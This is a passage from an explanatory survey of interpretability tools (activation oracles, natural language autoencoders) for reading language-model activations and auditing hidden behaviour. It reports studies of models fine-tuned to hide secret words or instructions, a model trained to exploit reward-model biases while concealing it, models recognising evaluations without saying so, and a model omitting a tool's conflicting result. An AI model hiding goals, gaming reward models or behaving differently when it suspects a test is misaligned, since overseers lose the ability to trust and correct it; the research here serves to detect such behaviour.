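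None of these improvements would reveal what the other 90% of the variation contains. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the features in an SAE's dictionary lined up with the J-space. Most of the others concerned syntax and bookkeeping, which is reassuring if the SAE had found the right features. But Viswanath, who repeated one of the experiments on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, reports in a forum comment that content inserted outside the J-space affected the model even when it denied that anyone had inserted a thought.

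The line-breaking experiment shows that a model can use a quantity skilfully even when the lens shows no trace of it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens could also miss harmful behaviour if training had reinforced it until it became automatic.

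## Models trained to answer questions about activations

A lens lists tokens without showing how they are connected. An activation oracle is a verbalizer, a language model that describes another model's activations. It can answer a question such as "Is the model uncertain about something?" in a whole sentence. Because it can write anything, it can also write a plausible sentence unrelated to the activation.

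### Putting an activation into a prompt

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build an oracle from a copy of the target model, the one they want to read. They usually leave the copy's own weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. To ask about three activations from layer 18, they write a prompt with the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and a question in plain English. After the copy's second layer, they add one of the target's activations to the copy's own activation at each placeholder:

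h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the copy's activation, v is the target's, and the bars stand for a vector's length. The formula scales v to the length of h and adds it to h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) to get (3, 9). An earlier design replaced h with v. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this at the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

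A verbalizer works better when it starts as a copy of the model it reads than when it starts as an unrelated model, probably because a direction in one network can be meaningless in another. Li and colleagues trained one verbalizer based on Llama and another based on Ministral to read Llama's activations. Across six kinds of factual question, the Llama verbalizer's accuracy ranged from 41% to 84% and the Ministral verbalizer's from 0% to 20%.

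### A million questions with known answers

Training adjusts the adapter to make the correct answer to each question more likely. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training data | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA conversations | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The instructions given to the target |
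| Classification tasks | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before this? | The text itself |

The conversations come from *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, another language model writes an instruction for the target, such as to talk like a pirate, and a question and answer about that instruction. The target processes a conversation under this instruction while the researchers record its activations. The answer therefore describes the instruction, and nobody has checked that the activations contain this information. If the target ignored the instruction, the answer would still be "like a pirate". The 2026 conference version of *LatentQA* calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled".

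The classification labels can contain human mistakes, which pose the same risk as for any decoder trained on wrong labels. The nearby text needs no labelling, so researchers can produce as much of it as they like. Adding it improved most results even when Karvonen and colleagues kept the total number of examples at 400,000.

All three kinds of data have correct answers only because researchers already know, or assume, what the activation should contain. They cannot write a training answer about something they do not know the model represents. An oracle can help find such things only if it generalises from the known cases to the unknown ones.

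### Secrets stored in the weights

To test this, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B gives hints about one secret word but never says it. Karvonen's team recorded a model's activations in response to the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" They then asked the oracle for the secret word, and it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations.

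In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier activation method. Methods that only prompt the target did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests. The oracle took less effort to use, since it needed a single question, while the earlier methods used pipelines that people had tuned for each task.

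A fourth test used models fine-tuned on harmful advice, such as advice about risky investments. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the oracle the difference. An AI investigator that read the oracle's descriptions scored about 2 out of 5, the score given for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. A specialised method scored about the same.

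The oracle was not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, so these results show generalisation. But fine-tuning on one secret may leave an unusually strong signal. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations. The oracle detected it before another language model could detect any change in the text. They suggest that fine-tuning on a secret may similarly add a large, constant direction. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by making 90% of the fine-tuning data for the Taboo models ordinary chat.

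### Right answers from the wrong source

On most other tasks, an oracle can answer correctly by easier means. It can recover the input text from the activations and answer from that (text inversion), or it can rely on what it learned in training as a language model.

Li and colleagues showed that a common benchmark can't rule out either. The benchmark contains questions about facts such as the currency of the United States. The target reads a text that mentions the country, and the verbalizer receives the activations and the question. Li and colleagues compared a verbalizer trained on LatentQA with an ordinary copy of Llama that received the text and the question but no activations. Both were right 64% of the time. With Ministral, the model without activations did better, at 68% against 61%.

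This showed that the input text was enough to answer the questions, but not that a verbalizer could recover that text from the activations. Li and colleagues therefore trained another network to reconstruct the input from Llama's layer 15 activations, then gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, Llama was again right about 64% of the time. The verbalizer may have worked differently, but its score doesn't show that it did more than recover the input and answer from it.

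To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, the researchers fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people. In the first version, each person's traits matched the apparent origin of their name. The verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time, although it had never seen the biographies. When the researchers shuffled the traits among the people and retrained the target, its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical traits better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In a third version, with invented names and traits, the verbalizer scored zero on all six traits.

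The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the target may not retrieve a person's favourite food when it processes their name, but only when prompted for it. Karvonen and colleagues mention that probes reached only 25% on a related version of this test. The reverse experiment, by Li and colleagues, avoids this problem. They taught the invented facts only to the verbalizer, so the target's activations could not contain them. The verbalizer still gave the "right" answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the trait. Guessing from a short list of invented foods or games may account for some of this, but it cannot plausibly explain a rate of 45%.

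Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test on oracles trained on the full mix. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14%. Training also improved accuracy when the oracles had to choose between two answers, so they had not just become better at phrasing a guess. This partly answers the objection that verbalizers report their own knowledge, since these facts existed only in the target's weights. But most answers were still wrong, even from an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, which was trained somewhat differently and reached 35%.

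### Identical words, different situations

Jakkli and colleagues tried the released oracles on tasks closer to what a safety researcher might want. They gave the target model, Qwen3 32B, two versions of each of 25 logic and maths problems, one complete and one with a fact missing. They inserted the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to", into the target's reasoning on both versions, and gave the oracle the activations over those words. An oracle that recovered only these words couldn't distinguish the two versions, but one that detected the target's confusion could. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases, and never named what was missing. It reported missing information 59% of the time for the complete problems.

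On arithmetic problems that the target had to answer immediately, the oracle kept predicting 10 or 12, even for 1 + 1. When the target was working out how many ice cubes were in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the target was considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens." Of 77 questions about reasoning on varied problems, 49.4% got answers too generic to be wrong, such as that the model was uncertain about its calculations.

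The oracle sometimes identified why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. To test whether the oracle was reading more than nearby text, the researchers changed the earlier mistake but not the words at the measured positions. The oracle gave the correct new reason in 8 of 15 cases, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword from just before those positions.

The study also encountered the problem that worried Li and colleagues, that a verbalizer might answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. Some Chinese models lie about politically sensitive topics, and researchers hoped that an oracle could reveal what these models know. But the oracle was built from Qwen, which had already learned the censored facts, and its answers were at least as good when it was given no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of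 the study, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

### Confidence and accuracy

An oracle that makes mistakes could still be useful if people could tell which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle often answered even when its confidence was low. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ways to measure this confidence on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each of four oracles.

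The simplest measure was to ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100. Another was to sample 20 answers and use the share that agreed with the most common one. In a third, called forced choice, the researchers gave the oracle the 20 possible secret words and calculated how likely it was to answer with each. The table shows how often the oracles were right and how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, given as AUROC (0.5 is chance).

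| Oracle | Right, free answer | Right, forced choice | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The Gemma 2 oracle's stated confidence was useless, because it wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 22% of cases. Agreement among its sampled answers was a much better measure of confidence, and the percentages were fairly close to the true accuracy after the researchers adjusted the sampling randomness. This adjustment needed only five secret words with known answers.

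Forced choice also raised accuracy, because most wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". The oracles had extracted more from the activations than their free answers showed. But someone searching for an unknown goal has no list of 20 possibilities and would have to rely on agreement or on the probability of the free answer.

Neither confound can explain the oracles' accuracy on this task. The recorded text never contained the secret word, so an oracle that copied the text would be wrong. Without activations, an oracle would get the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time, and all four oracles tested did far better. The task doesn't test for vagueness, because a single word is either right or wrong. It also doesn't test whether fine-tuned secrets are unusually easy to read.

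### Harder questions for training

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes some of the vagueness and confabulation to LatentQA. It argues that many of LatentQA's answers can't easily be read from the activations, so training on them rewards guessing.

They replaced it with questions about the target's own chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each chain in two and wrote a question about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The correct answer depends on what the target wrote next rather than on an instruction it received. This brings the training closer to the target's reasoning, but only to reasoning that eventually appears as text.

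Bauer and colleagues measured progress with AObench, a set of eleven tests with a combined score adjusted for guessing. The new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Training the oracle to predict nearby text in the target's reasoning, rather than in web pages, raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. Taking activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one added about 0.05, and doubling the strength of the injected vector helped slightly. Together, the four changes brought the score to 0.435.

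The benchmark's confabulation score, where higher is better, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial. Filtering answers by agreement among samples reduced confabulation further. On the secret-word task, keeping only answers that at least 8 of 10 samples shared raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

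They also think that some of the earlier tests were unfair to oracles. When asked why the target was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with 50, which was slightly better than Qwen3-8B with the full text. On a yes-or-no test for sycophancy, meaning giving in to the user's opinion, the original oracle almost always answered "no". Its accuracy was therefore 50%, but the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83. This tendency to answer "no" can't fully explain the poor result in Jakkli and colleagues' sycophancy test, because their scores of about 0.55 to 0.60 were already AUROCs. Their test used only ten prompts of each kind.

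The new recipe addresses the complaints about vagueness and confabulation better than the one about text inversion. In an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks with all the preceding text and no activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They consider this result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. If it holds, a person who has the text would gain little from the oracle. It would not prove that the oracle ignored the activations, because a copy of the target that reads the same text may recreate them internally. The oracles Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. The researchers expect training by reconstruction, which doesn't need anyone to write the answers, to be a better starting point.

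### What training teaches an oracle to leave out

An oracle can become unreliable even when it is trained on correct answers. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on the activations of each version. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was especially bad at finding "leaf". When tested on models that had been trained only on the word game and still gave hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so in 71%, and those trained on a model with the same secret word in 35%.

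A probe could still detect the word inside the oracle, and removing the adapter from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the oracle's ability to name it. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle favoured "moon" and vice versa.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same blind spot with models that had a fixation on Italian food or submarines. They suggest that the oracle learns to ignore the fixation because it affects the model's activations throughout the oracle's training, but the training questions are about other things, so no correct answer mentions it.

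Both teams used models that expressed the hidden trait fully, which is the worst case. But the explanation suggests a serious limit on auditing. If a model picked up a bad tendency early in training, there may be no clean version on which to build the oracle, and the strong Taboo results relied on having one.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Much of what auditors want to know, such as whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, varies from prompt to prompt, unlike a secret word that stays the same in every conversation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, but mentioned being evaluated unprompted only 2.3% of the time. Asking afterwards doesn't show what the model had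 recognised during the original conversation.

Donnelly and colleagues needed a label for each conversation, so they trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that write the symbol § in their answers when they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to keep writing the symbol but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. With a system prompt that identified it as one of these models, it used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and in 14.8% of ordinary user conversations. Adding a statement to the prompt that the conversation was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% everywhere.

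Donnelly and colleagues then took activations from before the symbol appeared and asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They had built the oracle on the original Qwen, so it could not have learned what the symbol meant. Its best version had a median AUROC of 0.632 across four datasets. With its adapter switched off, the same question and layer gave 0.362, but the best of the 18 combinations they tried gave 0.580, so the oracle's training added little. The best probe reached 0.661 and the best version of the J-lens 0.717. These best scores are all probably too high, because the researchers picked them from many versions after seeing the results.

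One objection is that oracles succeed only because fine-tuning leaves a constant signal. In this test, the answer changes with the prompt, so a constant signal isn't enough to get it right, and the oracle did poorly. The test still allows some shortcuts. In one dataset, prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

The label may also differ from what the oracle was asked to detect. The model used the symbol mostly for exam-like questions and seldom for prompts that seemed designed to test its intentions. On a dataset of such prompts, the original Qwen voiced suspicion about the prompt's purpose in 27% of its responses, while the trained model used the symbol in only 4.8%. An oracle that correctly detected this suspicion would be marked wrong whenever the model had not used the symbol.

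## Describing an activation in English and rebuilding it from the description

Unlike an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can be trained without questions whose answers are already known. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 and uses it to examine Claude models before release. The descriptions have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed, but most of their specific claims about the text are false.

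### A round trip through English

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that contains a special token, and replace that token's starting vector with the activation. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. It takes the description as input, and a final learned step turns the reconstructor's last activation into an estimate of the original.

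Let h be the activation, scaled to length 1, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training raises the probability of those that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

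Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the NLA rebuilds them as (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), each squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, and the FVE is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything less accurate than guessing the average scores below 0.

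An untrained copy of the target has never been given an activation in place of a token, so its descriptions are nonsense. The researchers therefore started with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages cut off at random points and listed what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" there. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on the reconstruction error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

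The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Starting from summaries, and penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting behaviour, has so far kept the text in English, but it doesn't ensure that the text is true. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "Rome" for every activation about Paris and "Paris" for every activation about Rome. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap, and the pair could score perfectly even though every one of those descriptions was wrong.

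In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) criticize the method because a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough to identify the activation, and a false description can do that too. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, drew the same distinction. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

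### A rhyme, a language and a wrong sum

The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where researchers could check a description by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model replied with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of its reply, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

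To test whether the model was using this plan, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two reconstructions, at various strengths, to the model's activation at the line break. At high enough strengths, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

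The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may just have made that word more likely. This objection applies less to another experiment, in which the prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token in the formula, and the resulting vector produced more odd answers than a random vector did. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

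NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When "vodka" was replaced with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. Across five such conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and rarely any other foreign language. The researchers guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found training data like this. An engineer might have guessed this from the replies alone, but the early mentions of Russian also suggested that the model was inferring the user's native language.

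In a third case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method, which traces how sparse autoencoder features affect an answer, also found a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active while the model read the question.

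### Signs that a model suspects a test

Anthropic mainly uses NLAs to find thoughts that a model doesn't write down. To measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had another model read the descriptions for those tokens. They counted the response if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model would do something destructive while coding, even though the model never voiced any suspicion in that test. In ordinary use of Claude, the rate was below 1%.

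Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the figures changed as expected. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences could have been due to chance.

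These checks provide better support for comparisons between situations than for the percentages themselves. The rule counts a response if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so sampling more tokens raises the rate. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, the rule would count 26% of responses. The rule can also miss suspicion. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA figure was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly mentioned a test, because the 50 tokens seldom fell near the mention.

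Another difficulty is that the verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6. Some descriptions mentioned SWE-bench, but the verbalizer might have recovered enough of the problem from the activation to recognise the benchmark even if the target had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than if the model were asked a follow-up question, because the verbalizer sees one activation and not the whole conversation. They accept that a verbalizer could in principle infer things that the activation does not contain.

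### The auditing game

For a test with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

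An AI agent then investigated the model. It won if it found the common cause, which was that the model knew about these biases and exploited them. Without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known reward model bias.

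This is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not what connected them. When agents could search the documents about the Oxford study, they often found them almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help.

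The NLA's own training included none of these documents, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model and so inherited whatever that model had learned about them. The verbalizer's descriptions might have come from this inherited knowledge rather than from the activations, as happens with some activation oracles. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find out what the model was trained to do, but it makes the game weaker evidence that the activations contained the motive.

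### Invented quotations

The description that correctly mentioned the rabbit also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which is not in the prompt. Such confabulations are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and compare each with the text the model had read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that in this comparison, claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about a person or thing in it 28%, and claims about details 24%.

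The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Anthropic's researchers therefore read descriptions for themes and repeated points, and use other methods to try to confirm what they find.

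Open models seem to fare worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. Depending on the model, the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the NLA's claims. These figures may somewhat overstate the error rate, because a correct claim about what the model expects to come next may have no support in the text so far.

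Even so, another language model that saw only these descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples suggests how a false claim can carry information. The source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but their spelling resembles the real surname, which may have helped the reconstructor.

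Errors like these are easy to find because anyone can check the original text, for example by searching the prompt for a white jacket. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. In the blackmail scenario, a description of Opus 4.6 included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", and there is no record of the model's reasoning to compare it with. Researchers can test some of these claims by editing the description, as with the rhyme, or by finding the training data responsible, as with the Russian replies. Most can't be tested in either way, so nobody knows how often they are false, or whether they are false more often than claims about the text.

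### False descriptions that score well

The summaries that start the training are guesses, because Claude wrote them from the text without seeing any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Zhang and Turner tested how much these guesses matter by changing them and training new NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this to all its descriptions, but training on the reconstruction error removed the irrelevant sentence within 100 of the 780 steps. Descriptions had a limit of 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes uses up space that could help identify the activation.

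It did much less to correct false text. In another version, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the passage but untrue. Of the resulting NLA's claims, 99.3% were implausible, meaning they did not fit the text, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from normal summaries. Few of the normal NLA's claims were plausible either, and the share fell from 21% to 7.6% as it trained on the reconstruction error.

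Part of the explanation may be that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Even when Claude wrote nonsense, it usually quoted the passage's last token correctly. *Some observations about NLA explanations* (2026), a study of 40,000 descriptions for a Gemma 3 model, found that nearly all had three parts, covering the document type, the nearby text and the last token. This layout follows the instructions for the starting summaries. Removing the part about the last token greatly increased the reconstruction error, while removing the other two changed it little. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on that last part alone and reached an FVE of 0.67.

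An NLA can get a high score largely by text inversion. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on Qwen3-8B without any information about what the model had worked out from those tokens. Descriptions could therefore reach an FVE in the range that Anthropic reports while containing little about the model's reasoning.

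Zhang and Turner's experiment used one small model and few documents, so its exact rates may not apply to Claude. Opus 4.6's NLA makes far more true claims than theirs despite having a lower FVE, 0.61, which is another reason not to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

### Looking for a hidden code

A verbalizer and reconstructor trained together could also develop a private code, for example by using different synonyms for different kinds of activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling a description's points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French, then giving the new version to the reconstructor. These changes preserve the meaning, so if the information were in the choice or order of words, the FVE should have fallen sharply. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

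Two other rewrites, removing contradictory claims and cutting the description to two or three sentences, did lower the FVE substantially. Both delete content as well as wording, so the researchers don't consider the drop clear evidence of a code.

These tests are good evidence against a code in the wording, but they can't detect one in the false claims. Translating a description into French would preserve a consistent swap of Paris and Rome, or an invented surname. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) judges each claim separately and uses a reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer and so would not have learned such private conventions.

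The writing got steadily worse during training, which is unsurprising since nothing rewarded good prose. Lek and colleagues found the same in their own NLAs for three open models, and also found that false or unsupported claims became more common as the FVE improved, whereas Anthropic's team had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in its Claude NLAs. The difference could come from the models, the training or how each team judged claims.

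### Maths without written steps

Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, tested whether NLAs reveal reasoning on problems whose solution steps people can work out. They gave open models about 900 school maths competition problems and required an immediate answer, so any reasoning had to happen inside a single forward pass. The verbalizer received the activation from just before the answer. They concluded that NLAs could "possibly, but definitely not reliably" reveal such reasoning.

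The table shows how Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions for Gemma 3 27B on the 123 easiest problems.

| What the description contains | Before 45 correct answers | Before 78 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer Gemma gave, among others | 84% | 47% |
| That answer as the clear favourite | 42% | 0% |
| Some hint of reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% |

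In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description contained the formula for a slope, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. But a verbalizer that had recovered the problem and guessed the answer could have filled in these steps itself. This would also explain why the descriptions were much better when Gemma went on to answer correctly, since it is easier to make up steps that lead to a right answer than to a wrong one.

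Hu and Greenblatt could not rule this out. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation as well from the best of ten invented descriptions as it did from the real one.

The reconstructions were also too coarse to capture small steps reliably. When Hu and Greenblatt changed only the price in a problem about cans of soup, all three NLAs they tested had an FVE below zero on this narrow set of activations, meaning that guessing the average activation every time would have been more accurate. The Gemma NLA still captured some of the differences between prices, while the one for Qwen2.5-7B captured almost none.

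Editing a description can correct a model's answer, but this is weak evidence that the description was accurate. In one problem, Gemma had to find the smallest n such that 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite. It answered 561 instead of 6, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, the smallest of which is 561. When the researchers corrected this in the description and added the resulting vector to the activation, Gemma answered 6. But on a set of 65 problems, vectors made for the problem at hand corrected 11 answers, while vectors made for other problems corrected 10. Small disturbances of any kind may be enough to change such answers.

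These models may not have done much reasoning for an NLA to find. Gemma solved only 15% of the full set, and many of its answers may have been guesses. The NLAs for Claude models, which Hu and Greenblatt did not test, might do better.

Other outside tests have been more favourable. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of models hiding a secret word with those of the original models. NLA descriptions of the difference revealed the word in most cases. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blog's author and the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text. A verbalizer that only copied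 the text could not have produced this result, though the one tested may have drawn some of the conclusions itself.

NLAs have done less well at explaining why a model acted as it did. Bazzani and Mossing report that Karvonen, Ong and others tried to predict whether changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. NLAs and several other methods that read activations gave them no advantage over using the transcript alone.

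### Rewarding accuracy

Lek and colleagues propose changing what counts as a good reconstruction, because the usual reward gives no credit for some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A correct description of it as "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the description receives no reward.

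Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" is now enough to identify "right", so it earns a reward. Although truth was not directly rewarded, this method lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims on three open models from between 78% and 84% to between 61% and 73%. The descriptions remained about as useful for prediction.

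Bazzani and Mossing directly reward the verbalizer for accurate descriptions. A language model reads the text and several possible continuations, then scores each description for accuracy. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, largely by becoming vague. For an announcement about a Korean language programme that gave out Cornell gift cards, the usual NLA invented a link to Berkeley and Loyola in Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy described an academic event in a "likely university setting".

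Adding the reward only for the final 50 steps worked better. It substantially raised the accuracy of claims about the text with only a small increase in vagueness, and most other test results did not get noticeably worse. But the judge is instructed to ignore claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The reward therefore doesn't penalize invented claims about the model's reasoning, and it can make such claims more accurate only if the accuracy learned on checkable claims carries over to them.

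## Models that reason in vectors instead of text

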